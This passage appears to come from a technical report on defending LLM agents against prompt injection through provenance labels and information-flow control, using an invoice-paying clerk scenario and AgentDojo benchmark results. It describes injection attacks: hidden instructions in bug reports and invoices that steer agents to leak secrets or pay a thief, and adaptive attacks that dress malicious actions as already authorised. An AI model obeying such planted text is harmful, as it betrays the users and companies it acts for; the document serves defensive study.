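The first declaration refuses a payment while the agent's context is untrusted. The second refuses to post a comment if the context contains anything more confidential than public data. Three settings determine what happens when a call breaks the policy:

| Mode | What the framework does |
|---|---|
| Block (the default) | Returns an error and doesn't run the tool |
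| Ask | Shows the user the tool's name and the label that caused the problem, and lets the user override the block |
| Dry run | Tracks labels but lets every call through, so that a developer can see what enforcement would have stopped |

Microsoft recommends blocking for production systems in low-trust environments and the dry run for developers adding labels to an existing agent. The framework records approval requests and blocked calls in an audit log.

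In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports for a software project. One report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of secrets and post its contents in a public comment. The framework lets the agent read the file, because reading alone leaks nothing, but the secrets raise the context's confidentiality from public to private. When the agent then tries to post the comment, the framework blocks it, even if the instruction has fooled the model.

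The framework's check is coarser than the rules in the FIDES paper. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the announcement of the feature, says that a protected tool will not run if any of its inputs came from an untrusted source, but later explains that the framework checks the labels of everything the model has read so far. This second test blocks a payment if the model has read the invoice directly, even when the clerk typed the account and the amount herself. Neither declaration lets a developer require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted body.

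Its confidentiality labels have three levels (public, private and user identity) and don't list who may read the data. The price on the invoice is private, although the supplier is allowed to read it. If a developer caps the email tool at public data, the confirmation is blocked. Raising the cap to private lets the confirmation through, but also lets the agent send the same price to the supplier's competitors.

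Microsoft's pages also give conflicting defaults for tools that a developer forgot to label. In its announcement of 20 May 2026, Microsoft says that the framework treats their output as trusted and asks whether a stricter default would be better. The documentation gives untrusted as the default. A developer should check which default the installed version uses, because under the older, trusted default, forgetting to label the PDF reader would switch off the integrity check for every invoice.

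### Checking data flows in the database

An agent's framework can check only the calls that pass through it. Data-flow control moves the check into the database, where it applies to every agent that uses the data. Summers, Mohammed and Wu proposed this approach in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), and DAPLab has since released a working version.

An administrator writes a policy that names a source table, a destination table and a condition. DAPLab's example is a tax agent that copies expenses from a table of receipts. One policy requires every expense to come from an actual receipt, and the database rejects an expense that the agent has made up, even if its values happen to equal those on a receipt. A similar policy for the clerk's company might read:

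```
SOURCE REQUIRED Suppliers SINK Payments
CONSTRAINT Suppliers.id = Payments.supplier_id
       AND Suppliers.bank_account = Payments.bank_account
ON FAIL KILL
```

An agent that types the thief's account number into a payment breaks this policy, because the number doesn't come from the supplier table. The database can detect this without an upload label. The upload rule forbids payments from using a particular source, while this policy requires them to use the supplier table. The second approach is safer when labels might get lost, because it blocks any value with no known history.

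The software enforces a policy by rewriting each query before it reaches the database, so that the query itself tests the condition. The database therefore doesn't have to record the full history of every row. DAPLab says recording it can make a query 100 or more times slower. In DAPLab's published example, a query that took 100 milliseconds took 100.11 milliseconds with the policy in place. Summers and colleagues also found much lower overhead than with two methods that record full histories, though they tested only one simple policy on part of a standard set of queries.

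Summers and colleagues suggest a policy against prompt injection too. Every row has a field that records whether it has been sanitised, for example by a pattern check or a human reviewer. The field starts as false for anything written by a user or an agent. The database then removes every result that draws on an unsanitised row, so the agent never sees the attacker's text. This policy is stricter than the upload rule, which lets the agent read the invoice and restricts what it does afterwards. The policy also relies entirely on the sanitising step, and a pattern check has the same weakness as schema validation.

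The current version checks one query at a time, so an agent could first write the thief's account number into the supplier table and then make a payment that draws on that table, as the policy requires. The company would need a second policy, or Microsoft's approval workflow, to protect the supplier table. DAPLab's listed next research tasks are policies that span several steps and policies on data moving between an agent's tools. Until those exist, the database can protect the ERP record and the company's list of payments, but it cannot control an email that the agent sends through another tool.

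## What blocking prevents and which tasks it stops

A payment that the upload rule blocks may be a theft or money that the company owes a supplier. The rule's value depends on how many otherwise successful attacks it stops and how much legitimate work it also stops. Most published measurements of both come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024.

### AgentDojo and its banking suite

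AgentDojo simulates four working environments, each with its own data, tools, user tasks and attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Each test pairs one user task with one attacker goal. AgentDojo hides the attacker's instruction in data that a tool will return, such as an email or a file, and then runs the agent. One program then checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

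Zhong and colleagues give the size of each suite. Costa and colleagues classify the tasks by whether the agent can choose its tool calls in advance or must first read some of the data.

| Suite | User tasks | Pairs of task and attack | Tasks whose steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 144 | 7 |
| Slack | 21 | 105 | 9 |
| Travel | 20 | 140 | 2 |
| Workspace | 40 | 240 | 2 |

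The banking suite is the closest public test to the clerk's task. The agent controls a simulated bank account through eleven tools, one of which reads files. In Garby and colleagues' version, everything in a file is untrusted and a transfer needs a trusted recipient. The amount can be untrusted, as long as the recipient is allowed to read it. These policies would stop a payment to a forged account number on the clerk's invoice, but not an inflated payment to the right supplier.

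A strict label rule makes it impossible to complete tasks that ask the agent to read a file and then take an action that requires trusted data. Three of the sixteen tasks (numbers 0, 2 and 12) are of this kind. One file-based task in the suite asks the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a text file, which is close to what the clerk wants.

Unlike an accounts department, the suite has no ERP system, and its bank is a record in the test program's memory. Its files are already in the agent's storage, so no one uploads anything and the software has no PDF to parse. Garby and colleagues state in their prompt that no real money is involved, because models otherwise often refused to write code that moved money. AgentDojo results therefore show how label rules affect tasks like the clerk's, but not how they work with real uploads or a real ERP system.

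### What the checks cost on banking tasks

Garby and colleagues tested their agent, Randori, on all 16 tasks and 9 attacks, with three repetitions. This gave 48 runs without attacks and 432 with attacks for each of three models: GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. Randori's label checks were always on, but its planner could endorse untrusted values as trusted. They repeated the test without endorsement on two of the models. They also reran CaMeL on two models, both with and without its policy checks.

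| Agent | Model | Completed without attacks | Completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75% ± 18.9) | 281 of 432 (65% ± 6.7) |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 (75% ± 20.0) | 274 of 432 (63.4% ± 6.8) |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (64.6% ± 22.0) | 257 of 432 (59.5% ± 6.2) |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 (62.5% ± 24.2) | 260 of 432 (60.2% ± 7.2) |
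| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 (54.2% ± 23.3) | 243 of 432 (56.2% ± 6.8) |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (66.7% ± 23.4) | 96 of 135 (71.1% ± 7.7) |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (70.8% ± 21.4) | 104 of 144 (72.2% ± 7.4) |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (37.5% ± 26.6) | 70 of 233 (30% ± 8.1) |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (37.5% ± 26.6) | 148 of 357 (41.5% ± 7.9) |

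The figures after ± give 95% confidence intervals in percentage points. The intervals for runs without attacks are wide because three runs of the same task count as one observation, leaving only 16 observations. Many of CaMeL's attacked runs never finished, so the left-hand results are better for comparing the two agents.

Switching on CaMeL's checks cut its completed runs from 32 to 18 on GPT-5.2 and from 34 to 18 on MiMo-v2.5. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, even though the intervals for GPT-5.2 overlap (43% to 90% with the checks off, 11% to 64% with them on). Both results come from the same 16 tasks, and the checks make many of those tasks impossible.

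CaMeL's developers reported a much smaller drop in completed tasks across the whole benchmark. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Workspace and travel account for 60 of the 97 tasks, and an agent can plan nearly all of those before it reads anything. A company that wants an agent to process documents should expect a drop closer to the banking result.

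With both agents' checks on, Randori completed twice as many runs as CaMeL on GPT-5.2. Garby and colleagues attribute much of this to endorsement, but Randori also enforces only part of CaMeL's policy, less strictly, and rehearses its program on artificial data first. On MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 31 runs with endorsement and 26 without, while CaMeL completed 18. Endorsement therefore accounts for roughly 5 of the 13 additional runs on that model, and the looser policy and different design presumably account for the other 8.

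Without endorsement, Randori succeeded in six fewer runs on Qwen3.7-plus and five fewer on MiMo-v2.5, or about two tasks out of sixteen. This drop is much smaller than the confidence intervals, but it is consistent with tasks 0, 2 and 12 needing endorsement. The drop would probably have been larger if the models had been better at tasks 2 and 12, which they often failed even with endorsement.

Garby and colleagues say they measured and bounded how much endorsement weakens security. They tested two models with and without endorsement, and Randori stopped every attack in both conditions, so those results show no loss of security. They ran GPT-5.2, the only model on which attacks against Randori succeeded, only with endorsement. Both successful attacks depended on the planner endorsing a file that specified whom to pay, so their policy without endorsement would certainly have blocked them. How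 GPT-5.2 would have performed on the remaining tasks without endorsement is unknown.

### Attacks that planning stops without labels

Randori resisted 1,294 of 1,296 attacks (99.8%). This figure reflects both the label checks and planning before reading. For example, if the clerk asks for a summary of recent payments, the planned program contains no transfer, so a hidden instruction to send money fails even without labels.

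Garby and colleagues therefore divided the 144 pairs of task and attack into two groups. In 97 pairs, which they call Category A, the attack needs a tool call or file that the plan for the user's task would never include. In the other 47, Category B, the plan already contains steps the attacker could use. An attack on the clerk's invoice belongs in Category B because the clerk has asked for a payment, and the attacker only has to change where the money goes.

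| Agent | Model | Category A attacks stopped | Category B attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 291 of 291 | 139 of 141 |
| Randori, with and without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5 | 291 of 291 in each test | 141 of 141 in each test |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 98 of 99 | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 240 of 241 | 138 of 141 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 97 of 97 | 134 of 134 |
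| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 216 of 216 | 141 of 141 |

A single overall score doesn't show how results differ between the categories. An agent that stopped every Category A attack and no Category B attack would still score 67%. If it let through only a tenth of the Category B attacks, it would score almost 97%, but that failure rate would still be alarming for an agent that pays invoices.

A perfect score in Category B, 141 out of 141, means that the true rate of resistance is probably at least 92.4%. Garby and colleagues calculate this lower bound from 47 pairs rather than 141 runs because the three repetitions of a pair are not independent. An agent that failed once in every 14 such attacks could plausibly have produced the same score.

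The categories also matter for comparisons with other systems. Garby and colleagues mention two agents, TypeGuard and TACIT, that enforce their policies through the type systems of the programming languages Haskell and Scala. Both let the model write further code after it has seen untrusted data, so the plan offers no protection and every attack is effectively in Category B. TypeGuard resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack suite, and TACIT resisted all but one in two sets of 963 trials. For these systems, a near-perfect score is stronger evidence that the policy checks work than it is for Randori, where the plan alone should stop two-thirds of the attacks.

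When CaMeL ran without label checks, only 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded. Three were in Category B, and the two in Category A exploited the program described earlier, in which the contents of a file selected the tools. With the checks on, none of 588 succeeded. On these attacks, the checks therefore prevented fewer than one successful attack per hundred runs, and they stopped nearly half of the tasks that CaMeL could otherwise complete.

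There is little reason to think the benchmark's attacks are typical of those an accounts department faces. If they were, the checks would prevent too little to justify the legitimate tasks they stop. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks written without knowledge of the defence, and most of them try to give the model a new instruction, which current models are good at resisting. An ordinary forged invoice contains no such instruction, so this resistance doesn't help, but a policy that requires a trusted recipient still stops the payment. The banking suite therefore gives a reasonable idea of how much the checks interfere with legitimate tasks but probably understates what they prevent.

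### FIDES, TypeGuard and RTBAS

The same conflict between security and completed tasks had already appeared in 2025, when models were easier to fool. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, which hides untrusted data in variables, on all four AgentDojo suites with GPT-4o. Their attack named the tools the attacker wanted the agent to call. It succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and 21 times against FIDES when policy checks were off, and never succeeded against either when they were on.

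The benchmark's own program counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on. Costa and colleagues inspected these cases by hand and discounted them. Across all agents, they discounted cases where the program recorded a success although the policy had blocked the call, where the policy allowed the action, or where the attack changed only the wording of a text. Removing these cases is fair for judging whether the policy works as written, but it's less reassuring for the clerk, whose supplier may receive an altered email that the policy allows.

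The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Suite | Basic agent, checks off | Basic agent, checks on | FIDES, checks off | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |

The basic agent completes far fewer tasks with label checks on, because a single untrusted file restricts everything it does afterwards. FIDES's completion rate falls less when the checks are turned on, but it starts lower because GPT-4o handled the hidden variables poorly. This problem was smaller with a stronger model, o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. With o1 and the checks off, FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent.

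Most of the remaining failures were intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but once FIDES has read the file, it may no longer schedule a payment or change the user's details. One task that the policy should have stopped succeeded without breaking any rule. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction, and the agent judged a transaction suspicious from its amount, which was trusted, without reading the untrusted description. The agent would have missed a suspicious transaction with an ordinary amount.

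FIDES's test results are better than a company should expect from the upload rule, for two reasons. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels fitted the attacks in advance. Their test policies also didn't check tool arguments, so if the clerk had ordered the payment, FIDES could have sent the money to whatever account number the invoice contained. The upload rule blocks that payment, so it stops forged account numbers that these policies allow, but it also stops a larger number of legitimate tasks.

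TypeGuard uses a different technique but has a similar loss. According to Garby and colleagues, it completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers concluded that no secure policy could allow some of the data flows these tasks require, and suggested asking the user to confirm them.

RTBAS, which estimates what influenced the model, lost fewer tasks overall but also performed poorly on Slack. Without attacks, it completed 10% fewer tasks than an undefended agent when a second model judged what was relevant, and 7.4% fewer when it used attention scores. Under attack, the losses were less than 1% and about 3%, respectively, because attacks also distract an undefended agent from its tasks. On the Slack suite, however, the version with a second model completed only 22% of tasks and the version with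 attention scores 33%. Many of those tasks require the agent to read an outside website and act on its contents.

Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy. This result doesn't cover attacks in text wrongly labeled as trusted. In one workspace test, the injected instruction was in text the user had supposedly written, so the labels marked it as trusted and the system didn't track it. An invoice pasted into the clerk's message would cause the same failure.

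### How often an agent has to ask

In all these completion rates, a blocked task counts as a failure, but in practice the agent could ask the clerk or a manager for approval. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations overstated how much label checks reduce task completion, because they compared agents that had label checks and could never ask for approval with undefended agents that could take any action. Many commercial agents already ask before consequential actions, so a fairer comparison would count how many of those requests labels make unnecessary.

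In February 2026, they proposed two measures, which they call HITL (human-in-the-loop) load and TCR@k (task completion rate with at most k approvals). In plain terms:

```
approvals(run)   = tool calls in the run that break the policy
approval load    = approvals(run), summed over the completed tasks
completion at k  = share of all tasks completed with approvals(run) <= k
```

Under the upload rule, the planner's original program for the invoice needs three approvals, one for each action, so the run counts towards completion at 3 but not at 0. The safer version uses company records and needs no approval, so it counts towards completion at 0. Both programs do the same work, so a planner given the policy can save the clerk three interruptions by choosing the safer one.

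Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent that extends FIDES, on this principle. It reads each tool's policy in the tool's description and tracks the label on its own context. Before it reveals a hidden variable, it must write down why it needs the contents and which tool calls will follow. It can also ask the user to endorse the data once instead of approving each later action, which reduces ten approvals to one for an email with ten tasks.

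They compared four agents on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the results were:

| Agent | Approval load | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| One label for the whole context | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Adding labels alone removed a third of the approval requests, and hiding untrusted data removed many more. On this model, planning around the policy reduced requests only slightly further, though it raised the share of tasks that needed no approval. Planning made more difference on o4-mini, where Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, while Prudentia completed almost as many tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

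The load measure counts only completed tasks, so agents that fail often seem to demand less of the user than they do. Kolluri and colleagues saw that in most failed runs the agent kept attempting actions that the policy rejected. They exclude these attempts because a person would soon notice the lack of progress and stop the agent, but the user would still have to read some of the requests first. The measure also gives every interaction the same weight. Deciding whether to trust an entire file is harder than approving one payment to a named supplier, so replacing ten approvals with one endorsement doesn't necessarily reduce the user's work tenfold.

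Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit websites, and no attack succeeded. An agent without labels averaged 1 to 3.7 approvals per task, and attacks diverted it in 15% to 61% of tests, depending on the model and site. But WASP has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. Neither requires anything from the untrusted text, so the result is weak evidence about tasks like the clerk's, where the agent needs details from the file.

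In a smaller test of privacy leaks, Zhong and colleagues counted needless requests directly. An agent that asked before every tool call did so unnecessarily in 11 of 37 cases. RTBAS did so in 3 cases with a second model and 6 with attention scores, but each version also failed to ask in 4 cases where it should have. (The paper's definitions of the two error rates appear to be swapped, but its discussion of the results makes the meaning clear.)

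None of these studies tested approval requests on real people. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people approve every blocked call in a successful task and stop every call that comes from an attack, so the absence of successful attacks on AgentDojo depends partly on that assumption. Zhong and colleagues assume the opposite in their AgentDojo test, where the software skips every call that would need confirmation. A real clerk would fall somewhere between the two and would sometimes approve a theft. Kolluri and colleagues, like Tallam and Miller, warn of confirmation fatigue. Fewer requests may lead to better decisions, but nobody has shown this for agents that use provenance labels.

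### Attackers who know the defence

AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't test how a defence holds up against a thief who studies it and adapts. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the developers of twelve earlier defences, mostly based on training models or filtering text, had reported that few or no attacks succeeded. Other researchers then designed attacks against each specific defence, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

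In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues applied the same test to Progent, a defence that works outside the model. Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules. Ordinary code makes the check, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them as the task proceeds. The adaptive attack targeted that model by describing the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step, to try to get the model to add it to the list of permitted actions.

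The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. It covered eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites and was run three times.

| Suite | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

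The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the polite wording meant for the rule-writing model also made the instruction less persuasive to the agent. The low figure may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The workspace result doesn't test Progent, because the small model ignored the hidden instructions even without a defence.

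Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under the standard attack, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task. In the banking suite, the agent completed 31.9% of tasks with or without Progent. This is compatible with CaMeL's large loss on the same suite, because the undefended agent was already failing two-thirds of these tasks and Progent doesn't block data because of where it came from.

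This small, preliminary study has not been peer reviewed, and its authors work for a company that builds agent-security tools. Its results are consistent with those of Progent's developers, who reported success rates of 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks on a stronger model. Neither result shows how well an upload label would resist attacks, because Progent does not record where an argument came from.

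Narisetty and colleagues say the next attack to try is one that uses only actions the user has already authorised. A forged account number on the clerk's invoice is a simple example, because the clerk has ordered the payment and the thief changes only where it goes. Progent could stop this only with a rule listing the accounts the company may pay, but a provenance check could stop it without such a list. CaMeL does track provenance, but Narisetty and colleagues leave an adaptive test of it to future work.

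## How an exception grant is designed

Suppose the clerk's supplier has moved to a new bank, and the account number on its invoice matches nothing in the ERP system. The number carries the upload label, so the upload rule blocks the payment, just as it would if a thief had sent the invoice. To pay the 18,400 euros it owes, the company needs an exception grant, an authorised decision to let this number through.

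### What a grant changes

A company could try to get the payment moving in other ways, but most of them give away more than a grant does.

| Change | What it allows | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Role permission | The agent may make payments | When an administrator withdraws it |
| Policy change | Any payment may use an uploaded account number | When someone restores the old policy |
| Permanently removed label | This account number may go anywhere, in any later task | Never, because no trace of its origin remains |
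| Exception grant | This account number may go into one payment | After one use, or at a set time |

A role permission doesn't solve the problem. The agent already has permission to pay suppliers, and the rule blocks the payment because of where the number came from.

In RTBAS, by Zhong and colleagues, when the user confirms a call that breaks the policy, the software runs the call and adds the label of the agent's decision to the result. The confirmation therefore allows that one call without removing the label. If a manager allows the new account number into an ERP record on these terms, the record stays untrusted, and an agent that reads it in November needs a new approval before it pays anyone.

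The LLMbda calculus instead uses an `endorse` command, which returns a copy of the value with a better label. The copy passes every later integrity check. This is convenient when several steps need the same value, as the payment and the ERP record do, but one decision then covers every later use of the copy, including uses nobody considered. A company that endorses values this way should discard the copy when the task ends.

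### Endorsement and declassification

Endorsement makes an untrusted value count as trusted. Declassification means deliberately allowing a confidential value to reach readers it was closed to. They change different halves of the label:

```
original:      integrity = untrusted   readers = {accounts, supplier}
endorsed:      integrity = trusted     readers = {accounts, supplier}
declassified:  integrity = untrusted   readers = {accounts, supplier, auditor}
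```

Garby and colleagues build this separation into the rule for `endorse`. The result takes its integrity from the label the program specifies and keeps the original value's confidentiality. In one of their small test programs, a secret password stays secret after it is endorsed.

Paying an invoice needs endorsement because an outsider may have chosen the account that receives the money. Emailing the invoice's contents may need endorsement, declassification, both or neither.

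| Action | Endorsement | Declassification |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the account printed on the invoice | Yes, of the account and the amount | No, the company shares such details with its bank anyway |
| Email the amount to the supplier's address in the ERP system | No | No, the supplier may read its own price |
| Email the amount to the address printed on the invoice | Yes, of the address | No, if the company confirms that the address is the supplier's |
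| Forward the invoice to an outside auditor named by the clerk | No | Yes, the auditor is not a permitted reader |
| Forward the invoice to an address in its `note` field | Yes, of the address | Yes |

The two decisions also need different evidence. A telephone call to the supplier can confirm that an account number is right, but whether an auditor may see the price depends on a contract or a company rule. If the agent's window had a single "Allow" button for both decisions, a manager who had checked only the account number could release confidential prices by pressing it.

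### What a grant has to specify

Tallam and Miller call their mechanism "privileged", which implies that not everyone may use it, and leave the other details to the designer.

An exception grant first needs a rule for who may issue it. Neither the agent nor any model that has read the invoice can be allowed to, because the invoice's author could then include text that gets the exception granted. The clerk who asked for the payment is a poor choice for large sums. An accounts department usually has a list of who may release payments and up to what amount, and the grant can follow that list.

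The grant should name the exact value, not just the field. If it covered "the `bank_account` field of the invoice", somebody could replace the PDF after the approval, and the grant would cover the new account number. It should also name the tool and the argument, because an account number that is acceptable for one payment isn't necessarily fit for the supplier's permanent record, where it would receive every later payment.

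A grant for a payment needs to allow only one use. It should last long enough for the approver to act and allow for any daily deadline the bank may have, but the evidence gets older every day. A few hours is reasonable for a payment that somebody is waiting to release. For a monthly payment to the same account, verifying the account once and updating the supplier record through its own approval process is better than issuing a grant that lasts a year.

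Evidence for an exception has to come from outside the invoice. A telephone number printed on a forged invoice reaches the forger, so the approver should ring a number the company already had. The log should record this evidence with the decision. It should also keep refused and expired requests, because three refused requests for the same new account are a warning sign.

A complete grant for the clerk's payment might look like this:

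```
{
  "grant_id": "g-0417",
  "kind": "endorsement",
  "requested_by": "clerk-17",
  "rule_overridden": "payment: 'to' and 'amount' must be trusted",
  "source": {"upload": "upload-5512", "sha256": "9f2c...e1"},
  "call": {
    "tool": "send_payment",
    "to":     {"value_id": "v-0031", "value": "DE89370400440532013000"},
    "amount": {"value_id": "v-0032", "value": "18400.00 EUR"}
  },
  "evidence": [
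    {"claim": "supplier-2208 has moved to this account",
     "check": "call to the telephone number on file since 2023",
     "checked_by": "manager-04", "at": "2026-10-05T10:41:00Z"},
    {"claim": "the company owes this amount",
     "check": "equals the total of purchase order 7731",
     "checked_by": "software", "at": "2026-10-05T10:43:12Z"}
  ],
  "approved_by": "manager-04",
  "login_method": "password and hardware key",
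  "approved_at": "2026-10-05T10:44:30Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-05T14:00:00Z",
  "max_uses": 1,
  "labels_after_use": "unchanged",
  "use_log": [],
  "authentication_code": "e07d...5a"
}
```

The record covers only the payment. Posting the ERP entry with the new account number and emailing the address printed on the invoice each need a separate grant.

When the agent requests the payment, ordinary code compares the requested call with the one in the record, then checks the time, the remaining uses and the authentication code. It should mark the grant as used before contacting the bank. Otherwise, if the connection failed before the bank replied, the agent might try again and pay twice.

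The upload rule also blocks payments when an untrusted source influenced the decision to pay. A grant this narrow can cover those cases too, because the manager has decided that this exact payment should happen. The money goes to the account the manager checked, whatever led the agent to request the payment.

### Approving a tool and approving the exact call

A looser grant would let the agent use `send_payment` once with any arguments. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* defines both the looser and stricter grants and uses Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove what each one leaks.

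The definitions describe a runtime monitor, a piece of trusted software that allows or denies each tool call. Apart from reading the inbox, which both versions always allow, they amount to:

```
tool approval:  the user's approval sets   approved = yes
                a call passes if           approved == yes
                then                       approved = no

call approval:  the user's approval sets   approved = [exact arguments]
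                a call passes if           arguments == approved
                then                       approved = nothing
```

In the test case, an agent repeatedly reads an email, waits for its user, Alice, to approve a reply, and sends it. The agent's memory also contains private data that the plan never sends. An attacker's email tells the model to send this data, and the model obeys at the worst moment, after Alice approves her reply but before the plan sends it.

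| | Tool approval | Exact-call approval |
|---|---|---|
| The injected message | Goes out | Denied, unless the private data happens to equal Alice's reply |
| Alice's reply | Denied, because the injected message used up the approval | Goes out |
| What the attacker learns from the messages | The private data | Nothing |
| What the attacker learns from their timing | The private data | Whether the private data equals Alice's reply |

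The timing leak arises in the unlikely case that the attacker's guess about the data is right. The injected call then matches the approval and sends the reply one step early, which confirms the guess to an attacker who can time the steps.

An agent's security is judged against a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but with a model that never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if injections don't let an attacker distinguish any secrets that he couldn't also distinguish through the reference agent. By this standard, exact-call approval is secure against an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages. The proof covers every injected instruction to send something, provided that the model eventually stops obeying injections and returns to the plan.

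A limit on the number of calls fails in the same way as tool approval, because it doesn't control which calls go out. In another of the paper's test cases, a monitor allows one message per run. The injected message, which carries a secret reset code, uses up the limit, so the monitor denies the reply that the user wanted.

In the clerk's case, tool approval would let a hidden instruction use the manager's approval to pay the thief, leaving the supplier unpaid. With exact-call approval, an injected call could at worst make the approved payment slightly early. But the proof covers leaks of private data, not attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, such as a diverted payment. It also treats whatever the user approves as trusted. If the manager approves an account number that a forger wrote, the software will check the call against the forged number.

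### Deciding before or after the file is read

The manager in the example decides after the agent has extracted the account number. RTBAS prompts the user at the same point, showing the blocked call and its inputs. If the user refuses, RTBAS skips that call and continues with the others. Approval covers only the call shown, so this is close to exact-call approval.

Zhong and colleagues give a harmless example in which a user asks an agent to look up a recipe for Lamingtons, an Australian cake, and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list comes from a public website, so the purchase depends on untrusted text, even though the user asked the agent to buy what the recipe lists. The user can tell at a glance whether cocoa powder and desiccated coconut belong on the list, but can't judge the account number on an invoice that way. RTBAS defines the confirmation as a yes or no and includes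 no step for gathering evidence, so it suits the recipe better than the invoice.

Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built, decides earlier. Its planner writes the endorsements into the program before anyone opens the file. For the clerk's invoice, the relevant lines might be:

```
d = ask_quarantined(read_file("invoice.pdf"), ["bank_account", "amount"])
send_payment(to=endorse(d.bank_account), amount=endorse(d.amount))
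```

Because the planner finishes before the invoice enters the system, nothing written in the invoice can make it add an endorsement. But the planner also runs without access to the account number, so it can't approve an exact call and can only endorse a field for use with a tool, whatever value the file turns out to contain.

Garby and colleagues justify such an endorsement by the user's delegation. By asking the agent to pay the bill in a file, the user has authorised it to rely on that file. The endorsement records this authorisation and lets the agent complete tasks that the label checks would otherwise block. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that neither the label system nor any of their restrictions shows that the account number deserves trust.

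It is doubtful that the clerk meant to delegate that much. "Pay this invoice" could mean "send money to whatever account it gives" or "pay this supplier what we owe", and the planner, a language model, has to choose between them. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited a request of the first kind by replacing the contents of the file that said whom to pay. Garby and colleagues think information-flow control cannot stop this kind of attack without refusing to endorse files at all, and CaMeL's developers had already placed it outside their threat model.

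In Randori, a model therefore grants the exception based on how it interprets the user. The calculus does not prevent a careless planner from endorsing everything. A company could limit this by checking the finished program before it runs and sending any endorsement of an account number to a person.

### Counting the file's choices

Some values are safe enough to endorse automatically because the file can influence only which of a few allowed options the model picks. For example, the clerk's ERP entry needs a cost centre, the department that bears the expense. If the quarantined model reads the invoice and picks one of 16 cost centres, an instruction hidden in the invoice can make the model pick the wrong one but can't make it return a sentence or an account number.

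In FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, labels record the type of each answer, so a policy can accept such small-domain values automatically. Garby and colleagues note that FIDES was evaluated with this option off, so its benchmark results don't measure how well automatic endorsement works.

The file's influence is usually measured in bits. A choice among n values conveys at most log2 n bits, because that many yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one value.

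| Endorsed answer | Values the file can choose from | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| The one account on file for a supplier the clerk named | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the invoice is due this week | 2 | 1 |
| Cost centre | 16 | 4 |
| Registered supplier | 500 | About 9 |
| Any German account number | 10^18 | About 60 |

The bound in the last row has no practical use. Sixty bits is less than eight characters of text, but the possible values include the thief's own account, which is all he needs. Garby and colleagues' small-domain rule would also reject account numbers, as well as payment amounts, which are the values their banking agent most needs to endorse.

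Bits measure how many options a file's content can select from, not how much harm the selection can do. One bit can decide whether 18,400 euros leave the company. Nine bits can direct the money to any of 500 registered suppliers, which is a nuisance if they are all honest but allows theft if one is dishonest. Bits also add up over repeated use, so 200 invoices a month, each with a cost centre, pass up to 800 bits. This hardly matters for cost centres, because each wrong choice is a separate bookkeeping error that someone can correct.

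The order of steps in the software matters more than one would expect. The natural program tests whether the value is on the list and then endorses it. That fails, because the test reads an untrusted value. The control-context label inside the branch becomes untrusted, and the endorsement has no effect. Garby and colleagues therefore endorse first and test the copy:

```
bounded_endorse(v, allowed):
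    w = endorse(v)             # a trusted copy, not yet released
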